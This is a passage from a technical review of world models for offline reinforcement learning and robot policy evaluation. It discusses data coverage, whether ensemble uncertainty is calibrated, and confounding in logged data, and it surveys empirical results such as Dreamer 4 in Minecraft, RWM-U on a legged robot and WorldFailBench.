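Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". Their first evidence is an experiment in which they continued training while sampling all tasks equally often, because the 20 largest tasks supply 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest 0.7%. Resampling the data for both the tokenizer and the dynamics model improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels, compared with 0.42 when the same amount of extra training resampled only the tokenizer's data. The action-shuffling ratio rose by 0.29 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so balancing the dynamics model's data made it use actions more.

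In the second experiment, they collected 50 new episodes per task in several ways, trained the model further on them, and had a planner use it on the ten unseen tasks. The "curiosity" episodes came from a planner that sought trajectories with a high re-encoding residual. The last column gives a normalized task score, where a random policy scores 0.118.

| New data | Rollout gain over repeating the last frame (dB) | Action-shuffling ratio | Task score |
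|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.66 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.66 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.84 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 3.89 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All sources | 4.02 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

New data clearly improved the predicted images. Data from an agent that did nothing improved every measure of prediction, including the re-encoding residual, but the task score fell from 0.276 to 0.163, possibly because the planner starts its search from a policy that imitates the data. If the new episodes also updated that policy, it learned to stand still, and the task scores partly measure the quality of the imitation. The scores are also noisy, with three episodes per task. On ten familiar tasks, all the data sources together scored 0.308, slightly below the 0.316 from the do-nothing agent's data alone,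 so the increase from 0.276 to 0.325 could be partly luck.

The coverage explanation fits these simulators well, although the number of frames for a task predicts almost nothing. The training data contain random actions, noise, and expert actions with their signs flipped, so errors like those of the too-regular ball controller or the demonstrator who saw the bear are unlikely. The FuzzyBear error persists even with full coverage, however, and none of Hansen and Wang's experiments includes a variable that the demonstrator used but the model never received.

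### Right order, wrong size

A signal that ranks rollouts correctly by error is enough to discard the worst ones, but setting a safety margin also requires an estimate of how large the errors are. A model is *calibrated* if its stated uncertainty matches its errors. If the errors are normally distributed, about 68% should fall within one stated standard deviation and about 95% within two.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested ensemble disagreement as a measure of error in the robotic world model that adapts MOPO's penalty to real robots, using ten 20-second recordings of a four-legged robot. Over 100-step rollouts, the disagreement of the model's five-member ensemble had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. Yet only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected if the errors were Gaussian with that standard deviation. Reaching 68%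 would require multiplying the standard deviation by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. Tuning the penalty's weight could correct for a constant factor, but not for one that grows with the rollout.

Two design choices explain part of the shortfall. The members share 89% of their parameters, so they can disagree only about information the shared part represents. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to every member at each step, which keeps them from drifting apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, 33% of errors fell within one standard deviation. Fitting a separate multiplier for each rollout length on nine recordings restored the 68% on the tenth, but only 84% of errors at 100 steps fell within two standard deviations. For models tested on recordings they had not trained on, the multipliers worked in 72 of 180 cases.

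Calibrated probabilities can also be uninformative. A forecaster who says 90% about everything is calibrated if 90% of the forecasts come true. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a video model of a robot arm to estimate, for each small part of a frame, the probability that its error is below a threshold. The estimated probabilities matched the observed frequencies well, but their correlation with the actual error was −0.373 in the version with a fixed threshold and −0.172 in the version with an adjustable one. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that calibration on average doesn't guarantee calibration in rare, safety-critical cases.

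Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real episodes with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects and gripper coverings. The model's confidence dropped in the parts of the predicted picture that were wrong. These changes all affect what the camera sees, and the researchers chose gripper coverings that barely altered how the arm moves.

### A slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, changed the physics instead. They trained three predictors on the block-pushing task Push-T and ran pairs of simulations that were identical until something changed in one of them. The predictors forecast one step ahead from the last three real frames. The table shows how each quantity changed relative to the undisturbed simulation, and its last column compares the forecast with the actual next frame.

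| Change | Error in the block's position | Ensemble disagreement | Observed one-step surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove to the block | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

Disagreement fell when the floor became slippery. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of runs on the slippery floor. Disagreement rose most, by 13%, when only the lighting changed.

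A simple classifier could often tell from the same three frames the predictors received that the floor had changed. To find out whether the predictors used the block's past motion, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, this changed the error of the publicly released model, which they tested alongside their own, by less than 3%. The training data had only one level of friction, under which the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so its past motion added almost no useful information and all the predictors learned to ignore it. Khan and Šiljak's own three predictors had only about 5% of the released model's training steps, but the released model had the same problem, so more training alone is unlikely to fix it.

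Under familiar conditions, disagreement did rank the errors, with a correlation of 0.56 one step ahead, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth imagined step. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a similar limit when the way actions were chosen changed. Disagreement among five predictors ranked their errors with a correlation of 0.678 when a task policy chose the actions, but only 0.027 when the actions were random.

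Long rollouts can make disagreement misleadingly low. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent model behind Dreamer on four simulated tasks. Rollouts that started in unfamiliar states drifted back toward familiar ones within the model. Disagreement quickly dropped to its normal level, while the error in the body's position kept growing over 50 steps. The familiar states were mostly those of a successful agent, which may be why the model overestimated the rewards. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their model, where disagreement kept rising with rollout length, so the drift seems to depend on the architecture.

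### Agreement on the wrong answer

Agreement between ensemble members or between seeds doesn't show that a predicted effect is causal. Ensemble members differ in their starting weights and sampled records, so their spread estimates how much the prediction would change with another log *from the same behavior policy*. Members trained on the FuzzyBear log agree on 0.85 because they all learned from the same demonstrator, whose way of choosing whom to hug causes the error.

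Comparing rollouts from different random seeds isn't a reliable test either. If the demonstrator never hugs a grizzly, a model without the bear as an input predicts a reward of 1 from every seed, so the seeds can agree on a wrong prediction. Seeds can also disagree when the model is correct. A correct model of a fair coin gives heads for about half of them, because the outcome is random. Hansen and Wang treat variance across seeds as a sign of missing knowledge, which is reasonable in mostly predictable simulators but much less so in a hospital.

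The round trip through the tokenizer can't detect a confounded future, such as the late-braking car that stops on snow, because it looks ordinary. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a network on real transitions to judge whether a predicted state could follow from the current one. It separated good from bad predictions with an AUROC of 0.80 in one navigation task and 0.69 in another. They point out that any method that corrects predictions this way has the same general problem, because it can't distinguish the truth from an error that lands on a valid alternative future. A second detector, which checked whether the recorded action could explain the predicted change, scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

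Action shuffling can favor the confounded model. In the FuzzyBear log, the model that predicts 0.85 for a hug and 0 for running has a mean squared error of 0.10, which rises to 0.46 when the actions are shuffled, a ratio of 4.6. The error of the model with the correct value of 0.25 rises from 0.28 to 0.39, a ratio of 1.4. The test measures how much the action helps to predict the record, and a demonstrator's action is informative partly because it reveals which bear it is. For the ball, shuffling detects the rule in which the force has no effect, since its ratio is exactly 1, but does not detect the reversed rule.

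### Checks an evaluator can run

The evaluator therefore needs checks that a model can't pass just by learning the behavior policy's habits. The first check below requires only the log, the second requires only the model and some domain knowledge, and the other two require new or differently collected data.

| Check | Failure it catches | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error by rollout length, with the recorded actions | Errors that build up over steps | Any wrong effect of an untried action |
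| Response curve for one action varied alone | Ignored or reversed actions | An effect of the right sign and the wrong size |
| Data from a second policy | Habits of the first policy mistaken for physics | Confounding that both policies share |
| Small randomized trial | Confounding, for the actions tried | Small effects, and consequences many steps later |

The first check is to feed recorded actions to the model and plot its error at, say, 1, 10 and 100 steps against that of a trivial forecast such as the average state. Singh's results show why one rollout length is not enough. A robot model trained on single-step targets was slightly better at one step, on short stretches of data, than the same model trained on its own rollouts. After 368 steps, the single-step version's error was 5.9 times the other's, and on two held-out recordings it did worse than always predicting the average.

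A response curve plots a model's prediction as one action varies across its range, with the starting state and random noise held fixed. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) uses one for steering in a driving model. The predicted sideways shift of the scene followed the steering angle with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with −0.18 for a simpler regression model. However, the better model's shift was large enough to measure in only 18 of the 40 scenes. At the junction, a curve that shows late braking stopping more cars than early braking would make an engineer suspicious, and GALILEO's developers used such curves to spot the reversed allowance. The curve for hugging rises from 0 to 0.85, which looks sensible. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) points out that a model that reacts to an action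 may still react in the physically wrong direction.

In a simulator, the evaluator can also run the altered action from the same state. Vakalis did this for a simulated running cheetah, comparing the true and predicted effects of small action changes on its speed five steps later. All three models of one type did worse than a forecast of no effect, even though the current speed could be read from their internal states. Five models of another type avoided such severe errors. A model can predict rewards well and still have this kind of problem. Among five sizes of a third model, the largest was nearly the best at predicting rewards, but it had the largest error in how actions moved the task's variables, and its return collapsed when it was used for planning. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind and notes that it works only in simulation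 because it requires exact resets.

Outside a simulator, the nearest substitute is data from a second policy, which a log often already contains. Hospital records, for example, cover many physicians. Suppose a second group of drivers at the junction is less skilled and brakes early on 70% of icy approaches and 30% of dry ones. Early braking succeeds 79% of the time for them, against 73% in the first group's record and in the model fitted to it. The mismatch shows that the model is missing something, although neither figure is the true 85%. If the second group were as skilled as the first, its record would also show 73%, and the model would pass the check despite its error. For robots, the benchmark by Nam and colleagues includes data from a second source, with 400 episodes for each of eight tasks whose goals differ from the training goal.

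Only randomization removes the link between the action and whatever the demonstrator noticed. The trial can be small if the model's mistake is large. The model of the junction predicts that early braking does 14.5 points worse than late braking, when it actually does 27.5 points better. With 20 randomly assigned approaches for each action, the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, so the expected result lies about three standard errors from the model's prediction. Confirming a true advantage of two points would take roughly 10,000 cases per action. Nobody should randomize late braking on a public icy road, but it could be done on a closed track. In medicine, the usual candidates for randomization are treatments between which physicians are undecided. The result applies only to the actions tested, on roads like those in the trial.

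Passing one check is little evidence that a model will pass the others. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) found that, on two simulated tasks, models could rank policies correctly and still do little to make a real-world audit more precise. Once a policy is running, the evaluator can also measure the gap between each forecast and what then happens. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, that gap grew on the slippery floor and after the shove, while disagreement did not. But the gap can be measured only after the robot has acted.

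## Where have policies developed in imagination held up in the real environment?

The most direct way to test an imagined rollout is to run the policy in the environment the model imitates. For many systems this is a game or physics simulator, and for a few it is a physical robot. Several policies trained or planned from offline data have performed well there, and some clearly outperformed the behavior in the data. World models used to evaluate existing robot policies have a more mixed record.

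### Learning Minecraft from recorded play

To get a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone with it to make a better one, and then smelt iron for a third. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to do this without running the game during training. Their data were 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with the screen video, every action and a log of events such as crafting a furnace. Training had three stages:

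1. A world model learned to predict the next video frame from up to 9.6 seconds of earlier frames and actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players and to predict a reward for completing each of 20 tasks, such as crafting a stone pickaxe.
3. The policy then practiced inside the frozen world model, starting from recorded scenes.

The third stage minimizes

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot \mid s)\big],$$

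where $D^+$ contains the imagined steps that turned out at least as well as a value network expected, $D^-$ contains the others, and $N$ is the total number of steps. The first two terms make the actions in $D^+$ more likely and those in $D^-$ less likely. The last term penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the policy that imitates the players. Hafner and colleagues ignore the size of each surprise so that every task counts equally. This probably also limits model exploitation, since a wildly overestimated reward pulls on the policy no harder than a slightly overestimated one.

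Two other choices keep the players' intentions out of the model's predictions. The policy receives a label for the current task, but the label can't influence the predicted frames. Otherwise, the model could learn that diamonds tend to turn up when the task is to find diamonds. Half of the training sequences show a player completing a task. The world model learns to predict frames only from the other half, a uniform sample, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict that most attempts succeed.

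The table shows how often each agent reached each milestone in 1,000 one-hour games, all in newly generated worlds. The first agent only imitates. The second also imitates, but its network first learned to predict the video. Dreamer 4 is the second agent after practice in imagination.

| Milestone | Imitation from scratch | Imitation after video prediction | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
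| Planks | 95.7% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Crafting table | 93.5% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Stick | 95.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Cobblestone | 83.9% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 26.5% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 16.2% | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

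Practice in imagination made no difference up to the stone pickaxe, which the imitating agent already reached in nine games out of ten. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe by 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. It also made the agent faster at finding iron ore, which took Dreamer 4 an average of 9.9 minutes in successful games and the imitating agent 14.3. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven games and the imitating agent in none. If the two were equally good, all seven successes would go to Dreamer 4 about once in 128 tries, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, though its size is uncertain.

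Learning to predict video raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9% without any imagined rollouts, a larger gain than imagined practice added. The agent also had help with long-term planning, because a fixed script set its next task during the test, from collecting ten logs to mining diamonds. The discount factor is 0.997 per frame, so a reward 17 seconds away counts for just over a third of an immediate one. Imagined practice therefore probably improved skills that last seconds or minutes, while the script determined their order.

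Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model to test how it responds to deliberate actions. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a small wall or riding a boat, compared with five in Oasis, the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that the player had never built. People who start a wall usually finish it, so a model that depends too little on the player's actions will finish it for them. Dreamer 4's model still has a short memory and sometimes changes the items in the player's inventory.

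### Walking on a real robot

Singh found that the ensemble in one robotic world model ranked the model's errors well but greatly understated their size. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* reports that the same kind of model has produced policies that walk on real robots. The model, RWM-U, predicts the robot's velocities, joint positions and torques from the last 32 time steps, or 0.64 seconds. The variance among its five ensemble members' predictions serves as the uncertainty $u$. The policy trains on 4,096 imagined robots, each of which starts from a recorded observation and runs for 100 steps, or two seconds. As in MOPO, a penalty of $\lambda u$ lowers the reward at each step, but MOPO's rollouts are much shorter. The training algorithm is PPO, so the developers call the combination MOPO-PPO.

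The simulated data came from all stages of training a policy to follow velocity commands. The developers then ran that policy on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and replaced part of the simulated data with recordings from the robot. The table shows how well the resulting policies did on the real robot.

| Policy | Normalized score on the robot |
|---|---|
| Offline, 1,000,000 simulated transitions | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
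| Offline, 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Offline, 600,000 simulated and 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Offline, 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| The policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Trained online in a carefully tuned simulator, no world model | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The policy trained on the best mixture of real and imagined data clearly beat the policy that collected the real data. Its lead over the conventional method was only as large as the spread between runs. More real data made the policy worse, which the developers attribute to a lack of variety. The real recordings contain few falls and other risky moments, so a model trained mostly on them learns little about how a robot loses its balance.

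The results depended on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the policies earned high rewards in imagination, but the robots collided with things or failed to walk. With $\lambda = 2$, they stood still or barely moved. With $\lambda = 1$, both ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1 walked well. The evidence for choosing 1 came from running the policies outside the model, as Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to choose a temperature. Without a penalty, the method also failed on walking tasks in simulation, although it did well on a simple arm-reaching task when the data covered it.

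These logs are almost free of confounding. The behavior policy was a program, and its only input that the model lacked was the velocity command. That command affects the robot's movement only through the action, which the model does receive.

### Planning without rewards

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, tested how well planning inside a world model copes with poor data. Their method, PLDM, learns an encoder $h$ that turns an image into a list of numbers, and an ensemble of $K$ predictors that forecast how those numbers change with each action. To reach a goal image $s_g$, it looks for the action sequence that minimizes

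$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \big\|h(s_g) - \hat z^k_t\big\| \;+\; \beta \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathrm{Var}_k\big(\hat z^k_t\big),$$

where $\hat z^k_t$ is what predictor $k$ forecasts for step $t$. The first term favors getting close to the goal quickly, and the second avoids actions on which the predictors disagree. PLDM plans again after every action. Because the data contain no rewards, the same model can serve other goals.

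The main test is Two-Rooms, a simulated world where a dot must go through a door to reach a random spot in the other room. The standard dataset has three million transitions from random but fairly direct walks. A second dataset is of the same kind, but none of its walks pass through the door. The table shows success rates over three training runs and includes five methods without a world model for comparison. Four of them also appeared in the comparison with CauCRL. The fifth, HILP, learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, then trains a policy that can move in any direction in that representation.

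| Method | Good data | No walk through the door |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97.8% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| Contrastive RL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |

With plenty of good data, the world model, PLDM, did no better than the best model-free methods. It did much worse than HILP when the data included no trips through the door. PLDM's uncertainty penalty may have contributed, since it discourages transitions unlike those in the data, such as going through the door.

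PLDM did better than the others when data were scarce, succeeding almost 80% of the time with a few thousand transitions, while HILP needed more data than the other model-free methods. PLDM and HILP both coped well with episodes too short to contain a full route and with walks in which every step went in a random direction. The other methods did not, because they learn mostly from pairs of states and goals in the same episode and so are unfamiliar with distant goals. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, PLDM and HILP both reached the goal every time after training on 25-step episodes, although the route took about 200 steps. But each method had only ten attempts, and a method with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten about 6% of the time.

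PLDM's clearest advantage was in new mazes. After training on random movement in only five layouts, it reached goals in unseen ones, while all the model-free methods failed. Sobal and colleagues found that HILP's learned distances were accurate in the training mazes but wrong in new ones. The distance to a goal depends on the whole layout, but the effect of one step depends only on whether a wall is in the way, so a model of single steps has less to relearn. PLDM could also avoid a pursuer without retraining, by reversing the sign of the distance to the goal. All these environments are deterministic and fully visible, and the actions in the main datasets were random, so the experiments don't show how confounded data would affect the planner.

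### Adjusting the policy while it acts

PLDM searches for a fixed sequence of actions. Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026), in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, instead adjust the parameters $\psi$ of an existing policy just before each action. They first train a policy and a value network $Q$ with ReBRAC, an offline method that keeps the policy near the recorded actions. They also fit a diffusion model of the next state and a model $\hat r$ of the reward. At each real state, they run the policy inside the model for $H$ steps and estimate

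$$J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j\, \hat r(\tilde s_j, \tilde a_j) + \gamma^H Q\big(\tilde s_H, \pi_\psi(\tilde s_H)\big)\right],$$

where $\tilde s_j$ and $\tilde a_j$ are the imagined states and actions. Every part of this calculation is differentiable, so the computer can work out how a small change in $\psi$ would alter each imagined action and everything that follows. The method, DiffMPC, moves $\psi$ a little in the direction that raises $J$, takes one real action and starts again from the new state. Five to ten imagined steps and a single adjustment gave most of the benefit.

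On 15 D4RL datasets for simulated walking and running robots, DiffMPC raised the average score from 93.9 to 98.5, with ten training runs per dataset. The average rose on every dataset, with the largest gain, from 80.7 to 95.9, on the varied Walker2d data from a policy's training history. On six maze datasets, the average rose from about 78 to 85. The gains in the two largest mazes were 8 and 15 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 25 to 30.

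Larger or more numerous adjustments helped further on Walker2d, but on Hopper, where an episode ends if the robot falls, they could do harm by magnifying errors in the model and the value network. The method is also too slow for the ANYmal controller, which has to decide every 20 milliseconds. One decision took about 200 milliseconds at five imagined steps, compared with 0.4 milliseconds for the unadjusted policy. A version that generates each next state in one pass instead of ten kept most of the gain and cut the computing time for each predicted transition at least 15-fold. Deb and colleagues tuned the settings on one training run and reported results on others, which guards against lucky runs. But they tuned in the simulator that served as the real environment, which a user with only logged data would not have.

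### Scoring robot policies in a video model

Testing robot policies takes people, hardware and time, so several groups run existing policies in a video model and count the successes. A person or a vision-language model watches each imagined rollout and judges whether the robot succeeded. An early study, *WorldEval* (2025), fine-tuned a video model on 1,400 real robot trajectories and found a strong correlation between imagined and real success. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, the WorldGym paper, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model preserved the policies' real-world ranking and imitated arm movements well, but had difficulty simulating the objects the arm touched.

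Researchers usually report two measures. The *Pearson correlation* between predicted and real success rates is 1 when the two, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line. To compute the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), they find, for each policy, the other policies that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. They then average these differences over all policies. If two policies have real success rates of 60% and 50% and the model reverses their order, the MMRV is 0.10.

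*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) is the largest real-robot study of this kind. The team fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 video model on robot data and used it to test eight versions of one policy for a two-armed robot, with five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored the imagined episodes, which each lasted eight seconds. The model's predictions ranked the policies accurately and had a strong linear relationship with real success, but they were consistently too low. The whole study, including the changed scenes described below, used more than 1,600 real trials.

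Three other studies report high figures from smaller or more constrained tests. The last column compares each model's predicted success rates with those in the reference environment.

- *RoboScape* (2025) saved one policy for lifting an object at regular intervals during training, and ran each saved version 100 times in the model.
- *DreamTrue* (2026) gave its model sequences of actions from four policies on three simulated two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard setting.
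- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) took six policies from a public leaderboard and gave its model the actions of each in the same 90 sessions.

| Study | Reference environment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboScape* | Simulator | Pearson 0.953 |
| *DreamTrue* | Simulator, 240 action sequences | Rank correlation 0.937 over 24 conditions |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots, 540 sessions | Pearson 0.983, MMRV 0.002 |

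### What a high correlation can hide

If a world model predicted exactly half of every policy's real success rate, its predictions would still correlate perfectly with the real results. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) recommends using predicted success rates to rank policies even where they don't match reality, but they aren't enough to tell whether a policy succeeds often enough to deploy.

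The policies in a test may also be easy to rank. A policy usually improves during training, so the right order of its saved versions is mostly known in advance. These versions also tend to visit similar states, for which the model has data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

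*DreamTrue* and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* give the model a finished sequence of actions, so the policy never reacts to the model's predictions. The model can predict the outcome partly from those actions, because a robot that misses its grasp often tries again, while one that succeeds moves on to the next part of the task. Getting such a sequence for a new policy requires first running that policy in the real environment.

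Pooling different tasks can also raise a correlation. Suppose policies A and B succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% of the time on a hard one. A model that swaps the two policies on both tasks still has a correlation of 0.96 over the four results, because it correctly predicts more success on the easy task. The 24 conditions in *DreamTrue* also mix tasks, difficulty settings and policies. The study's finding about failed grasps is more informative. Ordinary world models often showed the robot completing the task after it had missed the object, most visibly for policies that seldom succeeded. The models had little data on such misses, perhaps because demonstrators rarely close the gripper on empty air. Additional "counterfactual" training lowered the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

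Several systems make prediction errors when the robot touches objects. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the predicted scene was usually stable until the robot touched an object, which could then fall apart or change shape. In one of the Veo videos, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

### When the scene changes

The Gemini Robotics Team also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. The team used an image editor to add a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then built matching scenes in the real world. For the team's best policy, the model correctly predicted that the soft toys would reduce success the least and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation with real success was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, but the correlation by itself is weak evidence because there were only four kinds of change. Across five policies,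 the predictions were less useful for unfamiliar objects because all the policies did badly with them.

The same method found dangerous behavior. When told to grab a red block quickly, the imagined robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The team reproduced both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. These examples show that an imagined failure can be worth checking, but not how many real failures the model would miss.

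In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such misses in seven world models. They ran five policies 50 times each on 20 tasks in the simulator RoboTwin, then ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in each model, where the policies reacted to the predicted images for the whole task. For each task, they correlated the policies' success rates in the model with those in the simulator, then averaged the correlations over tasks. They also compared the simulator with a second run of itself to measure the effect of chance.

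| World model | Correlation in success rates | Correlation in where the policies fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, run again | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |

The best model's predictions help somewhat in telling which policy is better, and several models' predictions don't help at all. None predicts which policies fail at which stage of a task. In one task, a policy had to pick up blocks and arrange them by size. In the simulator, 66% of attempts failed at grasping the smallest block and 16% failed at putting a block down. DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%, so a developer relying on it would work on the wrong skill.

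Zhang and colleagues then moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and kept 60 pairs of neighboring scenes where a policy's success rate in the simulator differed sharply. The models predicted too small a change in 400 of 420 cases. For example, turning a bottle 20 degrees further from its starting angle cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. The test is strict, because a model that predicted the same collapse 20 degrees later would also fail. Still, a developer who used these models to find safe operating conditions would get the wrong limits.

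Results on real robots were similarly uneven. Zhang and colleagues ran four versions of a policy on a G1 humanoid, 50 times each on two tasks. A2World best predicted how the versions differed in their types of failure when sweeping up trash, with a correlation of 0.51, but its correlation was −0.21 when collecting clothes. Correlations over four versions are very noisy, but these give no reason to expect a model that works on one task to work on another.

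These results and the high correlations reported elsewhere may both be right. Zhang and colleagues compare policies within a task, while the Veo study averages each policy over 80 situations, so differences on single tasks can cancel out. Zhang and colleagues did not test the Veo system, and their scores depend on how they adapted each model to the robot and ran it.

### What the successes have in common

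The policies that held up came from varied data. Dreamer 4 learned from thousands of hours of play in many different worlds, and RWM-U did best when most of its data included mistakes a policy made during training. PLDM could learn from random movement. Hansen and Wang's experiment with newly collected episodes also suggests that variety helps, although task scores rose less reliably than the quality of the predicted video.

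The policies trained in imagination also stayed fairly close to the behavior in the data. Dreamer 4 started from an imitation policy and was penalized for departing from it. DiffMPC started from a policy trained to stay near the recorded actions, and RWM-U and PLDM avoided regions where their ensembles' predictions disagreed. Of these policies, only PLDM's did something that no recorded agent had done from start to finish, when it joined pieces of short episodes or crossed an unfamiliar maze.

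The model also had less to predict correctly in training and planning than in scoring. RWM-U's rollouts lasted two seconds and DiffMPC's at most ten steps, each starting from a real state. After training, all of these policies received real observations again, so they could correct for small differences between the model and the world. A video model that scores a policy has to simulate the whole task, and each wrong image can change what the policy does next. The studies can't show which of these features matters most, because the successful systems have nearly all of them. The exception is RWM-U's penalty, which the developers varied, finding that the robots fell or froze at the extremes.

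Most of these systems use no explicit causal method, and none estimates a hidden confounder or averages over one. Dreamer 4 comes closest by separating the players' tasks from the predicted frames. Confounding was also not much of a threat in most of the tests. A program or a random process chose the actions for RWM-U, PLDM and the D4RL datasets. The Minecraft players saw the same screen as the model, though they could remember a cave from ten minutes earlier and the model could not. People who operate a robot by remote control may notice things that its cameras miss, but none of the studies measured the effect of this.

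No study here took a log in which the demonstrator reacted to something unrecorded, trained a policy in a model learned from it, and then ran that policy in the real environment. GALILEO's test on the food-delivery platform came closer, since the staff may have acted on information missing from the records, but it compared the new plan only with the staff's own decisions. None of the studies checked a prediction of what a different action would have done in a particular recorded episode.
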